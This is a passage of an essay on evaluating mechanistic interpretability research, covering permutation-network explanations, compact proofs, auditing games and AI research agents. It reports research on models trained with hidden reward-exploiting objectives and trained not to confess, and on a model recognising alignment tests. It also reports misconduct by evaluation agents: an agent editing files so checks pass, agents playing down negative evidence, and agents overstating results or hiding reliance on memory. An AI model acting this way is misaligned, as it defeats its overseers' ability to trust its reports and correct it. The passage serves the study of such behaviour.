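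They also explained how such a neuron could be useful. Suppose it helps to detect whether xy moves an object from place 5 to place 1. This happens if y moves the object from place 5 to some intermediate place and x moves it from there to place 1. The neuron can have these numbers:

| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(y), if y moves place 5 to here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
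| l(x), if x moves here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the two intermediate places are the same, the numbers cancel and the neuron stays off. If y moves the object to place 2 but x takes its object from place 1, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2. The neuron is active, which rules out every answer that moves place 5 to place 1. Some mismatches give a negative sum, which ReLU turns into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. With neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final place, the network can identify the permutation.

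Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that did not follow any subgroup's cosets, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where it amounts to multiplying 1s and −1s.

They argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted theirs equally well. In the standard representation, a permutation's trace is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus 1. The matrix account therefore predicts that an answer's score depends on how many objects it puts in the same place as the right answer does. The coset account predicts that the score depends on how many cosets the two answers share. For cosets like those in the example, the two numbers are the same, so data on the scores could not have decided between the accounts.

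### What both accounts had missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, began with the first team's observation that each neuron uses a single representation, and asked which combination of the matrix's entries it uses. For the standard representation, the answer involves the five corners. Each neuron has a pair of corners, b and b′, and a direction a:

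l(x) = the position along a of the corner that x moves onto b

r(y) = minus the position along a of the corner that y moves b′ onto

If the two corners are the same, xy moves b′ onto b, the two numbers cancel, and the neuron stays off. If the neuron is active, it lowers the scores of answers that would move b′ onto b. The coset example uses this mechanism, and its numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are the positions of the five corners.

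So both earlier observations follow from the same weights. The numbers come from the entries of a representation's matrices, as the first team found. These matrices only move five corners onto one another, so each number has only five possible values, which is why it is constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that their description of a single neuron's input weights is equivalent to the two earlier observations combined.

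The new findings were about how a neuron's input weights relate to its output weights, and how the neurons work together. In the networks that fit the account, the neurons in a circuit share the same direction a, cover all 25 pairs of corners, and give each pair equal total weight. The circuit's score for z then depends only on how z differs from the right answer, so a circuit that gets one pair of permutations right must get all 14,400 right.

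The account also explains a puzzling result from the 2023 paper. Chughtai and colleagues had trained 50 networks and found that they learned the standard representation more often than another that also uses four-by-four matrices. Wu and colleagues showed that the second representation needs at least ten points instead of five, and therefore at least 100 neurons instead of 25. Across all the group's representations, the fewer points a representation needs, the more often the networks learned it. This pattern is useful evidence because the frequencies were published before anyone proposed the explanation.

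### From an explanation to a guarantee

Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test than another list of patterns that fit, so they used compact proofs, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove something about its accuracy without trying every input.

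Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Running every possible input proves an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof based on a partial understanding of the network guaranteed 95.3 per cent with about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer. Shorter proofs that relied on more of the explanation guaranteed less, about 70 per cent in one case. The explanation didn't match the network exactly, and such a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as it could.

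For the permutation networks, the proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the idealised network's margin, the lead of the right answer's score over the best wrong one.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones in a way that reduces this lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference.

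If the margin is 10 and the differences could reduce it by at most 7, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the pair doesn't count, even though the network may well get it right. The share of pairs that count is a lower bound on accuracy. The new account makes the second step quick because the symmetry gives every pair the same margin, so one run of the idealised network is enough.

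A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee. It gives an idealised network unlike the real one, so the possible differences between the two are large and the bound is low. This also makes some researcher degrees of freedom harmless. The program that extracted the explanation from the weights was unreliable at one step, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the version with the highest bound. Doing this with a significance test would be cheating, but here every version gives a true lower bound.

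They trained 100 networks on the permutations of five objects. Checking every input took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and showed an average accuracy of almost 100 per cent. The proof from the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 50.4 per cent on average, but the bound was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. The proof from the coset account gave a bound of zero for every network.

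When the researchers examined the failures, they found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit their account. In some, the direction *a* varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of corners were missing. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent. Since 0.55 × 91.7 is 50.4, the 45 contributed practically nothing to the overall average. The researchers identified these networks after seeing the bounds, which would normally be suspicious, but the deviations are visible in the weights and break the symmetry on which the proof depends.

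I think the 45 failures are as informative as the successes. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported, so anyone who checked only for those properties would have counted every network as explained. The failed proofs showed the researchers that they didn't understand 45 of the networks.

The zero bound for the coset account is much weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal explanation into a proof, and they accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic. For example, the explanation didn't cover the bias term, which is large enough to ruin the bound. They also tried networks without a bias term, but the bound was still zero. A high bound from a short proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that the proof is poor, since someone else might write a better proof from the same account.

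The time saved is also smaller than it looks, because the 0.75 seconds does not include extracting the explanation from the weights. For a network this small, nobody needs a proof to measure its accuracy. The method would be more valuable for networks with too many possible inputs to check, but proofs for those networks are harder to write. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the need to write each proof by hand as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors are another obstacle, because they can add up from one component to the next until the guarantee is worthless.

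### Interventions that did not separate the accounts

Besides looking for patterns, Stander and colleagues had changed the networks in several ways and found that the results agreed with the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of this group are the whole group and the one that contains only zero, so the networks have no cosets to use in the way the account describes.

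| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations | Accuracy, 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of l(x) only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both l(x) and r(y) | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

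Every change has the same kind of effect, though the sizes differ, partly because the clock networks had trained for less time. Exchanging the weights ruins any network that has learned different weights for its two inputs, and reversing one sign ruins any network in which the two numbers need to cancel out.

The absolute-value result had seemed more specific. Loss on the permutations fell from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion, and Stander and colleagues considered this a strange property that the matrix account didn't predict. Wu and colleagues found a simple reason for it:

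ReLU(s) = (s + |s|) / 2

The s/2 parts cancel in the sum of the neurons' contributions, so only the |s|/2 parts affect the answer. Replacing ReLU with |s| therefore roughly doubles the scores. If the network's answer is already correct, this raises the probability it assigns to that answer and reduces the loss.

The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results were weak evidence for it because networks that work differently would pass the same tests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports "approximate cosets" in networks that do clock arithmetic, so a looser version of the account might apply to them. The version that Stander and colleagues tested can't apply to those networks because it uses exact subgroups.

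### A true observation and an unproven algorithm

The observations behind both early accounts were true, and later work supports them. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified version of the network. They proved that training drives each neuron towards a single representation, and that its input and output weights become related in much the same way that Wu and colleagues had found. The simplified network squares each neuron's summed input instead of applying ReLU, and it is trained on the complete multiplication table.

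In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used representations to predict, before training and from the multiplication table alone, which 16 of the 120 input dimensions a network would come to use. The theory left two candidate subspaces tied. At the end of ordinary training, a median of 90.5 per cent of the input weights lay in one of the two. When Jeong and colleagues confined a network to that subspace from the start, the network reached 95 per cent test accuracy after a median of 150 training steps instead of 64,050.

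The mistake was inferring an algorithm for the whole network from a property of its neurons. Neurons that each use one representation don't necessarily multiply matrices. Knowing that each neuron is constant on cosets isn't enough to determine how strongly it responds when the numbers fail to cancel, or whether the neurons together give the right answer the highest score. Both teams had evidence about the neurons and the final scores, but had not fully worked out how the neurons produced those scores.

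Chughtai and colleagues' paper doesn't show whether expectation caused this. They were extending an algorithm that Nanda and others had found in networks that do clock arithmetic. They write in their acknowledgements that the project started with a conversation at a party, and that Sam Marks, who took part in that conversation, contributed the core idea of the algorithm. So they may have had the answer in mind before they examined the network, but they don't say so, and nothing in the paper shows that they ignored contrary evidence. Stander and colleagues began with the same pattern of representations and changed their minds.

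Expectations also helped the third team. Wu and colleagues used an analogy with clock arithmetic to guess how the input and output weights were related, and one of them predicted that the matrices would move a fixed set of points onto one another. Both guesses were right when they checked the weights. The history is equally consistent with a more ordinary explanation, in which the first two teams found something real but ended their analysis one step too soon.

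### When several explanations fit

A more detailed account settled this dispute by explaining both earlier ones. Other disputes may not be settled this way. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle determine it uniquely. Explanations of a neural network may not be identifiable in this sense, because several may fit the evidence equally well.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A person might calculate this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A".

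The team began by looking for circuits, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2. They tested every possible subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and using causal abstraction to look for places in the network where it could be running. They tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in all. Unlike the perfect matches in random networks, these didn't depend on a very flexible map.

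As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one algorithm match. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four operations. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

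These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs apart from added noise, so an explanation has little behaviour to account for. A language model has vastly more inputs, which might rule out most alternative explanations, but it also has vastly more parts where they could be found. The team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, so the number of explanations that would fit one is unknown.

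Compact proofs make it harder for a vague explanation to pass, because a proof has to account for all the weights or assume the worst about them. They don't remove the problem, though, since two different explanations could both lead to short proofs with high bounds.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control a network. That standard is reasonable if competing explanations agree wherever someone intends to use them. But explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree on an untried input.

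## Checks by other people and by AI systems

Someone other than the researcher who proposed an explanation may be more likely to try an input that could disprove it, because they have less reason to stop once the explanation seems to work. But outsiders who have read the paper may share its expectations. To avoid this, researchers can plant an answer in a network and ask people who don't know it to find it.

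### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the faults of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it had learned these programs rate highly, even if users wouldn't want it. Four teams who didn't know the objective then had up to three days to investigate. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it didn't find the objective.

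The three successful teams didn't know the right answer in advance, so their results are better evidence than an ordinary case study. But they had both the weights and the training data, and a team can search training data for suspicious documents without knowing how the model works. The game therefore doesn't show how much their success depended on studying the network's internals.

One model and four teams are also too few to compare tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained the copies not to confess, some by imitating answers that gave nothing away and others by penalising confessions as well. This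 produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, used any extra tools it had, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if at least one guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
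| A helper model sets up many prompts in which the model writes the *user's* next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings that the model's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the network's internal activity. On the document-trained models that had only imitated evasive answers, the five tools that did use it raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. However, the agent saw only features that were active on 50 general questions, and some planted behaviours appear only in particular situations. A researcher who first noticed an odd answer and then studied the features behind it might do better.

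Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool that revealed good evidence when tested alone didn't always help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, sometimes it couldn't separate the useful output from the noise, and sometimes it had the evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion from it. A tool's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how well an investigation will go.

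### Why natural behaviours may be harder to find

Success in AuditBench depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on document-trained models, but its advantage on conversation-trained models was modest and largely disappeared when training had penalised confessions. Training on thousands of documents about one behaviour may leave unusually detectable traces that a behaviour which emerges by accident may not.

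The investigator in a planted test also knows that there is something to find. An auditor of a real model doesn't know this and would have to worry about false alarms. AuditBench doesn't penalize nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Including some models with no planted behaviour would show how often an investigator reports one anyway. Random networks provide a similar check on other methods. It would also help to know how often an agent that had never spoken to the model would include the answer in its ten guesses, since flattery is an obvious guess.

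Someone can find a hidden objective without understanding the mechanism behind it. To test understanding of a mechanism, researchers can build networks whose circuits they already know. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. If the program compares each word with the earlier ones and counts the matches, its designer knows which attention head makes the comparison and which MLP does the counting. A method for finding circuits should identify these parts and leave out the rest.

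But a compiled network keeps each quantity in its own place, while a trained network often mixes many features in the same neurons. This could be one reason the compiled circuits passed all the tests of Shi and colleagues and the indirect-object circuit failed them all. InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues (2024), is a compromise. Its networks are trained to respond to swaps of internal activity as a chosen circuit would. Their weights look more natural, but someone still had to be able to write the circuit down. A method could therefore recover every such circuit and still miss computations that no person would have thought of.

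### Turning activity into text

Some newer tools describe a model's activity in sentences, so researchers don't have to label features themselves. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a piece of activity and another to rebuild the activity from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, though the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training. In a planted-answer test, agents with this tool did better than agents without it and could succeed without the training data that the winning teams had in 2025.

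Such descriptions are hard to score because usually nobody knows what they should contain. WorkspaceBench (2026) addresses this with 3,356 questions, in 27 groups, about the intermediate values a model uses while processing text. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a guide to tools of this kind, recommends WorkspaceBench's account of what a good tool should be able to do. The benchmark's name comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence that models have a privileged set of representations they can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing.

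*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses three smaller sets of prompts to compare tools. The first has 102 passages about a concept they never name. The second has 92 factual questions with an unstated middle step, like the one about Dallas. In the third, the model has to focus on or mention a topic while it processes an unrelated sentence. Natural language autoencoders named more of the hidden answers in the first two sets than the paper's own method, but their descriptions were about four times as long, which gave them more chances to include the right word.

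Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, describe a subtler problem that they call text inversion. A model's activity contains a lot of information about the text it has just read. A tool could recover the words "capital" and "Dallas" from that activity, infer "Texas" itself, and be marked correct even if the model had never represented Texas. Bauer and colleagues studied "oracles", language models that answer questions about another model's activity, and found that they also make things up and give vague answers. Changing how the oracles were trained improved their accuracy only marginally.

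The answer key can be wrong too. It is correct only if the model answers the Dallas question by way of Texas, but Claude 3.5 Haiku also seemed to have a direct path from Dallas to Austin. If a model used only that path, a tool that correctly left out Texas would be marked wrong. Questions that the model gets wrong would make a better test. If a model answers "Sacramento" because it has confused Dallas with a Californian city, a tool that reads the model's activity should report California, while a tool that only reconstructs the text will probably report Texas.

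### Judging an explanation by what it can do

Google DeepMind's team recommends measurable proxy tasks, which require no answer key. These tasks are most informative when an insight has to outperform a simpler method.

Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, illustrates this with Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared perfectly aligned in tests for misaligned behaviour, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. The researchers compared its activity on prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". They subtracted the difference while the model ran, after which it seemed to stop treating the tests as tests. Nanda points out that detailed reverse engineering contributed nothing to this.

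The example also shows that a useful result can have more than one explanation. If the model misbehaves more after the subtraction, it may have stopped recognising the test, or the change may have made it less careful in general. Someone who counted only misbehaviour would see either as a success. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would help to distinguish them, as would checking whether the model became worse at other tasks.

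Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed its view of sparse autoencoders after comparing them with simple methods. When the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, the autoencoders performed worse than linear probes and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activity to change its behaviour). When the researchers didn't know what was happening and needed ideas, the autoencoders were "actually pretty great". A team that tested only known concepts would have concluded that the tool was useless. But if the researchers had only browsed the autoencoders' features, they might never have learned that a probe does some of the same work better.

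It is much easier to measure how well a tool detects a known concept than whether it gave someone a good idea. If researchers insist on measurable tasks, they may therefore favour methods for finding what they already expect. If they require explanations to be useful, they may also reject a correct one that has no use yet, such as an account of a tiny network that multiplies permutations.

Even a simple task can have a misleading measure. Lan and colleagues answer people who think practical success is enough by pointing out that someone still has to define success. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied their AI research system to Evo 2, a model that generates DNA. The system strengthened a feature associated with alpha helices, which are coils found in many proteins. Predicted helix content rose from 43.8 to 56.6 per cent, while strengthening a random feature left it at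 43.2. Stronger changes produced even more helix, but far fewer of the sequences could still encode a protein. Anyone who measured only helix content would have chosen a setting that damaged the model's output.

### Reviewing claims in public

Most researchers don't publish the checks they run on other people's work. Lan and colleagues cite a forum comment by someone who retested the indirect-object circuit with a stricter method. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect, and the commenter wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers. The result is useful to anyone relying on the circuit, but it isn't enough for a paper, and a reader of the original study is unlikely to find it.

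Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post such results at any time, including failed replications and unfinished experiments. The platform would also record what each claim depends on. If a measure later proved faulty, the platform would mark every claim that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. In the group-multiplication dispute, two peer-reviewed papers disagreed for some time before anyone reconciled them.

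Users would debate and revise a set of guidelines as well. The paper starts with these:

| Pitfall | Matching check |
|---|---|
| The explanation fits the examples shown but fails on wider data | Try altered inputs and data from other sources |
| The researchers show only favourable tasks or examples | Use random or complete samples, and report failures |
| Nobody knows whether the method would find the same thing anywhere | Repeat it with random networks or scrambled labels |
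| The claim rests only on correlations | Remove or replace the components |
| A probe finds information that the model may not use | Follow the probe with an intervention |
| Patching results depend on how the researchers altered the prompt | Use several sets of prompts, and report how much the results vary |
| A feature misses cases that its label should cover | Measure recall, and test for absorption |
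| Steering stops working on unfamiliar inputs | Test it on varied benchmarks |

Researchers already knew about all of these checks. The proposal would make it easier to see whether anyone had carried them out for a particular claim. At present, someone who spends a month confirming a published circuit gets little credit. The proposal would give them some, through public profiles that list their reviews, replications and negative results.

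The platform is untested, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would depend on users it doesn't yet have. Features such as votes on claims and estimates of how likely they are to be true could also create problems. If most users expect language models to plan ahead, their votes will favour evidence of planning. Lan and colleagues present the scores as suggestions and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. A record of failed checks would probably be more useful than a score, because readers could examine the failures.

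### Rerunning the experiment

Reviewers often lack the time to run a paper's code, so they judge the written account. Lin and Liu's 30-paper audit relied on even less than that. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads the code, runs it and compares the results with what the researchers wrote.

MechEvalAgent checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence and whether the code follows the plan. It then tries to repeat the experiment without seeing the original report, and another agent compares the two sets of results. Finally, it tests whether the findings hold for new models or data.

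Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents had produced 20 of them, ten replicating known results and ten exploring open questions, and people had written the rest. More than 90 per cent had at least one reproducibility fault, although many of these were ordinary software problems such as missing packages. More seriously, seven of the 30 (23.3 per cent) lacked adequate justification for their conclusions.

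One AI agent studied the indirect-object task and reported that its results "strongly" supported the expected circuit. Its own figures showed that the circuit kept −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, meaning that on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. The published circuit had kept 87 per cent. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the full model, but didn't say that it had used only the first 20 examples. On the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72. Leaving out the other examples made the result look worse, so the agent wasn't hiding a failure, but its report would still have misled readers about what it had measured.

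To test how well MechEvalAgent worked, three people checked the same research with the same checklists. They found 87 faults, of which MechEvalAgent caught 67. It also reported 51 that they had missed. In one project, the human checker complained that the researcher had switched to a different model for no reason, while MechEvalAgent found a line of code that made the switch only when the first model failed to load. But it missed that a figure supposedly describing a neuron's effect on a whole task came from translation alone.

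These results are promising but less independent than they sound, because the three human judges had helped write the paper and only one of them checked each project. MechEvalAgent ran three times and recorded a fault if it found one in any run, which gave it more chances to find faults than the human judge had. Still, its advantage came from rerunning the work rather than from reading it more carefully. When Bai and colleagues stopped it from running the code, or let it read only the final report, its agreement with the human judges fell from above 80 per cent to about 45 per cent on average.

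The system also had some of the faults it was supposed to detect. In early trials, it sometimes edited the researchers' files so they would pass, or played down negative evidence when the instructions were unclear. Stricter instructions and limits on file access mostly prevented this.

### When the model has read the paper

Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent with the −4.2 per cent result relied on its memory of the published circuit. A language model can report an expected result from memory without using the evidence, whereas a person might read one into ambiguous evidence.

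*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* shows why this makes published findings a poor test. The researchers gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six known circuits and asked it to explain what each one did. The agent proposed several hypotheses, designed experiments and revised its ideas, using about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system that answered in one go from a fixed set of results. A score based on the final answers therefore did not reflect the agent's better investigation.

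Claude could also list the heads of the indirect-object circuit and their functions without running anything. It didn't mention this during the analysis and mostly avoided the published terms, so readers of its explanations would not have known that it already knew the circuit. In another task, where a model keeps track of which object is in which box, Claude guessed an algorithm similar to the published one. It may have worked this out rather than remembered it, since such a simple task has a limited number of sensible solutions.

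To find out whether the agent used its evidence, the researchers gradually replaced the experimental results with shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

When α was above 0.7, performance fell substantially, so memory alone can't explain the agent's success. At lower values, performance hardly changed. The agent may have still recognised the pattern through the noise, or used its memory to fill in what the evidence no longer showed.

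The agent isn't always wrong when it disagrees with a published explanation. One study labelled an attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent didn't consistently find this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. A test that treats the published label as correct would count the agent's result as an error.

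The researchers propose a measure that doesn't need published labels. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should have little effect on the model's output. They exchange the weights that decide where each head attends, then separately the weights that decide what it copies, and average the two effects:

distance = ½ × (effect of exchanging where they attend + effect of exchanging what they copy)

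A good grouping puts heads with small distances between them in the same group. On the indirect-object circuit, the published groups scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, random groups scored −0.28, and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. The score is useful for checking which heads belong together, but not whether anyone has described their shared function correctly.

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the problem of memory when they tested Mechanist, a system that generates hypotheses, runs experiments and reviews its own results. They chose 16 recent papers and gave the system only each paper's main claim, with no access to the paper or its code. Human experts scored its work between 83.3 and 92.2 per cent on use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis. Claude Code, a general programming agent, scored about 9 to 13 points lower. Two AI judges also ranked Mechanist first overall,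 by smaller margins.

This is good evidence that Mechanist can carry out a sensible experiment, but weaker evidence that it can discover whether a claim is true, because each claim indicated the expected result. If all 16 claims were correct, a system that tended to confirm any claim would rarely reach a wrong conclusion. Adding false versions, such as a claim that names the wrong layer, would show how often Mechanist rejects a false claim. Claude may also have learned about related work in training, even if it had never seen these particular papers.

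The system can't recall the answer to a new question, but it can still reuse an existing interpretation. In the small model Pythia-1B, Mechanist identified one attention head that seemed to help the model answer questions about what another person believes. Switching it off reduced accuracy on these questions from 86 to 34 per cent, while switching off random heads had little effect. Three other heads seemed to help the model answer factual questions correctly when someone in the prompt believed something false. Without them, accuracy on factual questions fell from 78 to 21 per cent, but accuracy on questions about the other person's belief rose to 100 per cent.

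Wang and colleagues compare this with human psychology, where another person's belief can interfere with someone's own judgement, and describe it as a "mechanism theory of belief". A simpler possibility is that the three heads promote the fact the model has memorised, whatever the question. This would explain why removing them helped with questions about false beliefs. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the heads do the same thing when the prompt doesn't mention anyone's beliefs.

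Researchers can also test whether an AI agent is relying on memory by renumbering the attention heads of GPT-2 small. Reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change what the network does, as long as each head's weights move with it. An agent that relied on the published numbers would then describe the wrong heads, while one that relied on its experiments would be unaffected. Asking a second language model to judge the first is a weaker safeguard when both have memorized the same circuit, as Claude and its judge, GPT-5, had.

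## What a case study supports, and how to report it

A researcher who relies on experiments rather than memory can still claim too much from them. For example, "The model finds the capital by way of Texas" could mean any of four things, each needing different evidence: that the model did so once, that it usually does, that language models in general do, or that this step is the main reason for the answer.

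| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The mechanism occurs here | An intervention in the original model, on this prompt, with a result that rival explanations don't predict |
| It is common in this model | A random sample of prompts, a rule fixed beforehand for what counts, and an estimate of how often the method misses the mechanism |
| It occurs in other models | The same test in models that differ in size, developer and random seed |
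| It is the main cause of the behaviour | A comparison with the other routes to the same output, and a measure of what remains when this one is switched off |

Claims about how widely a mechanism operates and how much it affects the model's answers don't imply each other. A mechanism could operate on every prompt but hardly affect any answer, or it could fully determine one answer and not operate on any other prompt.

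One good example is enough to show that a mechanism exists. In their list of limitations, Lindsey and colleagues describe their results as "only claims about specific examples". They think planning in poems is probably more widespread, but they don't mean to claim it. They are less careful in the introduction, where they write that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally, which is a claim about frequency. Someone who read only the introduction would think the paper had shown more than the case studies support.

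### What "about a quarter" means

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Readers can infer that a skilled team using this method on similar prompts should expect most of its graphs to be disappointing, and that every published case was selected from a larger set of attempts. But the figure depends on the method, the prompts and the team's standards, so it doesn't measure how much of what Claude does the team understands. Even in the successful cases, Lindsey and colleagues believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the explanations are correct, since an explanation can be satisfying and wrong.

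It is also very weak evidence of how common any mechanism is. Suppose a team tries 100 prompts, gets insight into 25 and finds a mechanism in 10 of those. The mechanism could occur in anywhere from 10 per cent of the sample, if it is absent from the other 75 prompts, to 85 per cent, if it is present in all of them. The graphs can't narrow this range, because the team couldn't interpret those 75.

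The failures are not a random subset either. Lindsey and colleagues list the kinds of prompt that tend to defeat the method:

- prompts longer than about a hundred tokens;
- long chains of internal reasoning;
- obscure names or disguised wording;
- answers whose reasoning is spread over several sentences, with no single decisive token;
- answers copied from earlier in the prompt;
- questions about why the model did *not* do something.

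A team that mostly tried short factual questions would therefore report a higher success rate with the same tools. Lindsey and colleagues don't say how many prompts they tried or what mix of types they used. A table of attempts by prompt type would be much more useful than the overall success rate, and would take little extra work if the team kept a log.

### Moving from one model to others

Biderman and colleagues point out in *Position*, their paper on training dynamics, that most circuit studies cover only one model, often at a single point in its training. As a result, researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small usually don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, or in a second GPT-2 small trained from another random seed.

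Whether a finding about a circuit holds in other models can depend on how researchers describe the circuit. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues, who followed circuits through training and across model sizes. The general mechanisms stayed the same, but the components that carried them out changed considerably. It may therefore be true of many models that some attention heads detect the repeated name, even if only one model does this with head 5 in layer 8.

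A feature can also appear in another model without playing the same role. Maar and colleagues found a feature for words that rhyme with "night" in both Gemma2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, it was also active on the newline where the model can plan its next rhyme, but in Llama it wasn't. It would therefore be wrong to report that both models use the feature to plan at the newline.

Similar diagrams from two models are encouraging but fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen note that circuits for multi-step questions in Gemma-2 2B "look similar" to those in Claude, a vastly larger model. But people group the features in these diagrams by hand, and they may group them similarly because they know the published result. Zahedi and colleagues provide better evidence because they repeated the intervention in another Gemma model, swapping one American state for another, and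 got the predicted capitals.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of which findings should carry over to other models. It suggests checking for several kinds of correspondence between models, such as whether a mechanism develops the same way during training. Its comparison found striking consistency between training runs that differed only in random seed. Developmental milestones were also highly correlated across models, with some differences in timing.

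Research on induction heads comes closest to a general finding. These attention heads continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, so if "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, they help the model predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". Biderman and colleagues call them arguably the best-studied mechanism in language models. Olsson and colleagues first showed that these heads form at the same time as models get better at learning from examples in a prompt. Later studies complicated this link by showing that models rely less on the heads for a task once they have memorised it in their weights. Even this claim should therefore be reported with the stage of training it applies to.

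### One conversation about law schools

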